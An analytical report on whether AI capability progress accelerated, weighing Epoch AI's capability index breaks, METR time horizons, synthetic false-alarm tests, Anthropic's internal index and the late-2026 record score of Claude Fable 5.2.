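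WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It is the only one of the four that consists of a single benchmark throughout, so it comes closest to a fixed-basket check. Epoch AI points out that WeirdML V2 allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in training. The data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real break could have gone unnoticed.

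The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, so developers can train models on them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. The acceleration could therefore be real but narrower than an index of general capability suggests.

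### Reasoning models and the date of the break

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. That is five months after the estimated break date and more than three weeks after the end of that date's 90% interval. If reasoning models caused the bend, the fitted date is too early.

Most of this mismatch comes from the shape of the fitted line. Two segments that have to meet cannot represent a sudden jump. On the separate lines of September 2026, reasoning models start about 4.7 points above non-reasoning ones and then improve faster. If we extend both lines backwards, they cross in early February 2024. A continuous line has to bend between that crossing and the jump in September, and April falls in that range.

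A probable dating error in the data had little effect on the result. The original analysis listed Gemini 1.5 Pro with a record score of 132.3 on 24 May 2024. Epoch AI's later data list the May version at 127.2 and a September version at 132.7, so the original entry probably combined a later score with an earlier date. Without that entry, Claude 3.5 Sonnet takes the record in June. Rerunning the regression with this correction moves the break to about the start of May and raises the ratio from 1.85 to 2.0.

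In the same months that reasoning models appeared, models began to spend more computing power on each answer, and developers used more reinforcement learning. An index line can't separate the effects of these changes, and Epoch AI uses "reasoning" as a loose label for all of them. In Epoch's comparison, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted later scores nearly as well as the two separate lines did, so the case for some acceleration is stronger than the case for a sudden break.

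### METR's time horizons

METR measures task length by the time human experts need, and its main figure, the time horizon, is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Epoch AI applied its break analysis to these time horizons and found a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

Epoch AI's published data include horizons of 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, about 30 minutes for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The horizon doubled about every eight months between the first two models and every four months between the last two, so the pace doubled, an increase well above 40%. The difference probably arises because Epoch AI's data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and growth was faster between GPT-2 and GPT-4 than in the year and a half after GPT-4.

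The recent pace is also uncertain. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon runs from 109 to 1,225 minutes. If we instead end the second period with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which came out five days earlier and has a horizon of 162 minutes, the doubling time is a little over five months.

Because the ECI now includes time horizons, its agreement with them is weaker evidence than it seems. The Rosetta Stone paper offers a cleaner comparison, since its benchmarks don't include time horizons and it still found a speed-up of 1.95 times. However, its measure and METR's time horizons share a bias towards fields in which automatic checking is easy. The paper says that its benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and METR's tasks are all software.

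### How often the method raises a false alarm

The Rosetta Stone paper also tested the detection method on synthetic data, where the true pace is known. In a typical test, 600 simulated models appear at random times between 2020 and 2030. The capability of new models rises steadily until the start of 2027 and faster after that, while the difficulty of 30 simulated benchmarks keeps rising at the old pace. Each model receives scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the method uses only scores between 5% and 95%. It estimates every model's capability, fits a line with one break to the frontier, and raises an alarm if the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one exceeds a set threshold.

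The paper's figure of two to three months for detecting a doubling holds when noise is moderate and all models speed up. Noise affected detection time the most. An eightfold increase in noise, from the lowest level to the highest, made detection take about four times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a fraction did. The paper gives that fraction as 25% in one place and 10% in another. Fourfold and eightfold accelerations were not much easier to detect than a doubling.

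The researchers then generated data with no acceleration. The method raised an alarm in 38% of these cases on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. If a real doubling has a 10% chance of happening in some period and the method always catches it, an alarm would raise the probability to only about 23%. The paper therefore recommends using the method to flag possible accelerations for people to investigate by other means.

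The ratio of 1.95 in the real data falls just short of the paper's threshold of 2. It is better evidence than the same ratio in a new alarm would be, because it is based on a year and a half of records after the break. A monitor designed to detect an acceleration within three months would have only a few new records.

The false alarm rate may be higher outside the simulation, because every simulated model has a single kind of ability and a changing mix of skills therefore cannot create a false bend. Epoch AI notes that the paper simulated a single abrupt break, whereas real accelerations might be more gradual.

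### Anthropic's internal index

In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic introduced an internal version of the ECI, called the AECI, and applied it to its own models. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own.

Anthropic wanted to know whether its progress was speeding up. It took the highest-scoring setting of each Claude model, kept only the models that set a new high, and fitted two lines to their scores over time, one before a break and one after. It placed the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn, rather than searching for the best break. The slope after the break was 1.86 to 4.3 times the slope before it, depending on the model chosen.

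Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes behind the lower figure. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year.

A single model above a steady trend can produce a spread like this. Suppose a developer releases a model every three months and gains 3.75 points each time, or 15 a year, but the latest model gains 8. If we put the break at the model just before the latest, the later pace is 32 points a year, about 2.1 times the earlier one. If we put it three models before the latest, the later pace is about 21 points a year and the ratio is 1.4, because two ordinary gains are averaged with the unusual one.

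Mythos Preview's score is uncertain because most of the benchmarks are easier than the model's estimated level, and Anthropic says that few are hard enough to measure its score precisely. The company estimated error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and the error bars for Mythos Preview were quite large.

Anthropic's internal scores are also only weakly linked to the public ones. Anthropic says that only a few models and evaluations connect the two sets, so readers cannot compare AECI scores with Epoch AI's. The trend line includes only Anthropic's own models, so the weak link matters less if the company ran them on many of the same internal tests. It would matter more in a comparison with another developer's models.

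Anthropic ran several of the checks described above. It left out families of benchmarks and groups of models, and it refitted the index at each past release date with only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break when it was new. The company calls the ratio relatively stable under the removals, but concludes more cautiously that the size of the bend varied significantly as it changed the data and the method. It names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, because another reasonable selection could give the model's strengths more or less weight.

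The public ECI is a rough outside check, although its September 2026 data have no entry for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's best score rose by 14 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. From Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose by 23 points a year, about 1.7 times as fast.

The frontier line for all developers did not bend in the same months. Its records of March, April and June 2026 all lay within 2 points of the 14-point trend. Anthropic was about 3 points behind the leader when Claude Opus 4.5 came out and had taken the lead by June, so part of its faster pace was catching up. A bend in one company's line therefore does not by itself show a bend in AI progress as a whole.

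Anthropic believes that its own bend is real, and it also investigated whether AI had caused it, which no test on an index line could show. After interviewing the people involved, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without significant help from AI models. It concedes that this is the evidence it is least able to support in public, because the details are sensitive.

### Claude Fable 5.2 and the trend

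The newest candidate for a bend dates from November 2026. *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, reported on 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2, released two days earlier, had a record ECI of 174. The previous high was 169, for GPT-6 Astra. The 5-point gain came about two months after GPT-6 Astra, but would take more than four months at 14 points a year.

Epoch AI's September 2026 trend gives a best guess of 167.9 for a new record-setter on 9 November, with a 90% interval of about 164.4 to 173.9. Claude Fable 5.2 is 6 points above that forecast, at the upper edge of the interval. None of the 13 records used to fit the trend was more than 2.2 points away from it.

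But the comparison mixes two versions of the index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* had earlier put GPT-6 Astra at 166, almost exactly on the trend, but by November its score was 169. New results or a new fit must have raised it, and Epoch AI switched to its Bayesian method that month. If the scale moved up by 3 points for both models, Claude Fable 5.2 would be at about 171 on the September scale, which is 3 points above the line and well inside the interval.

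| Model | ECI | September trend at release | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 161.7 | 160.1 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), earlier score | 166 | 165.3 | +0.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, November score | 169 | 165.3 | +3.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 174 | 167.9 | +6.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, less 3 points | 171 | 167.9 | +3.1 |

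Epoch AI could run the September method on the November data to measure how much of the difference comes from the refit. Without that test, we can't say whether the record is an outlier or came slightly early.

The choice of benchmarks also affects which model leads. In the same analysis, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. A combined score can therefore rise because of progress in one field, so a bend that appears in both field indices would be more convincing evidence of a change in the models than a bend in the combined score alone.

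A single point has little effect on the long-run slope. Adding a score of 174 to the 13 records in Epoch AI's regression raises the pace since September 2024 from 14.2 to about 15.6 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2 later in November. A similar score from a second developer makes a fluke in one model's results less likely, but it doesn't rule out an error in the estimated difficulty of the hardest tests, which would shift both models' scores in the same direction.

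Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested these two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The result is a reason for caution in interpreting a score of 174, but it is not evidence for or against a bend. To show a change of pace on this measure, Epoch AI would have to give the same tasks to older models and report how close each came to the standard.

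The September trend reaches 174 in mid-April 2027, so if no model beats that score before then, Claude Fable 5.2 was just ahead of an unchanged trend. If new records continue at 14 points a year from 174, the best score will be about 181 in May 2027, and the trend line will have jumped once, as it did with the first reasoning models. If the pace has doubled, the best score will be about 188. The 7-point gap between these two forecasts is about as large as the error on a single frontier model's score, so it will take several records to tell a jump from a bend.
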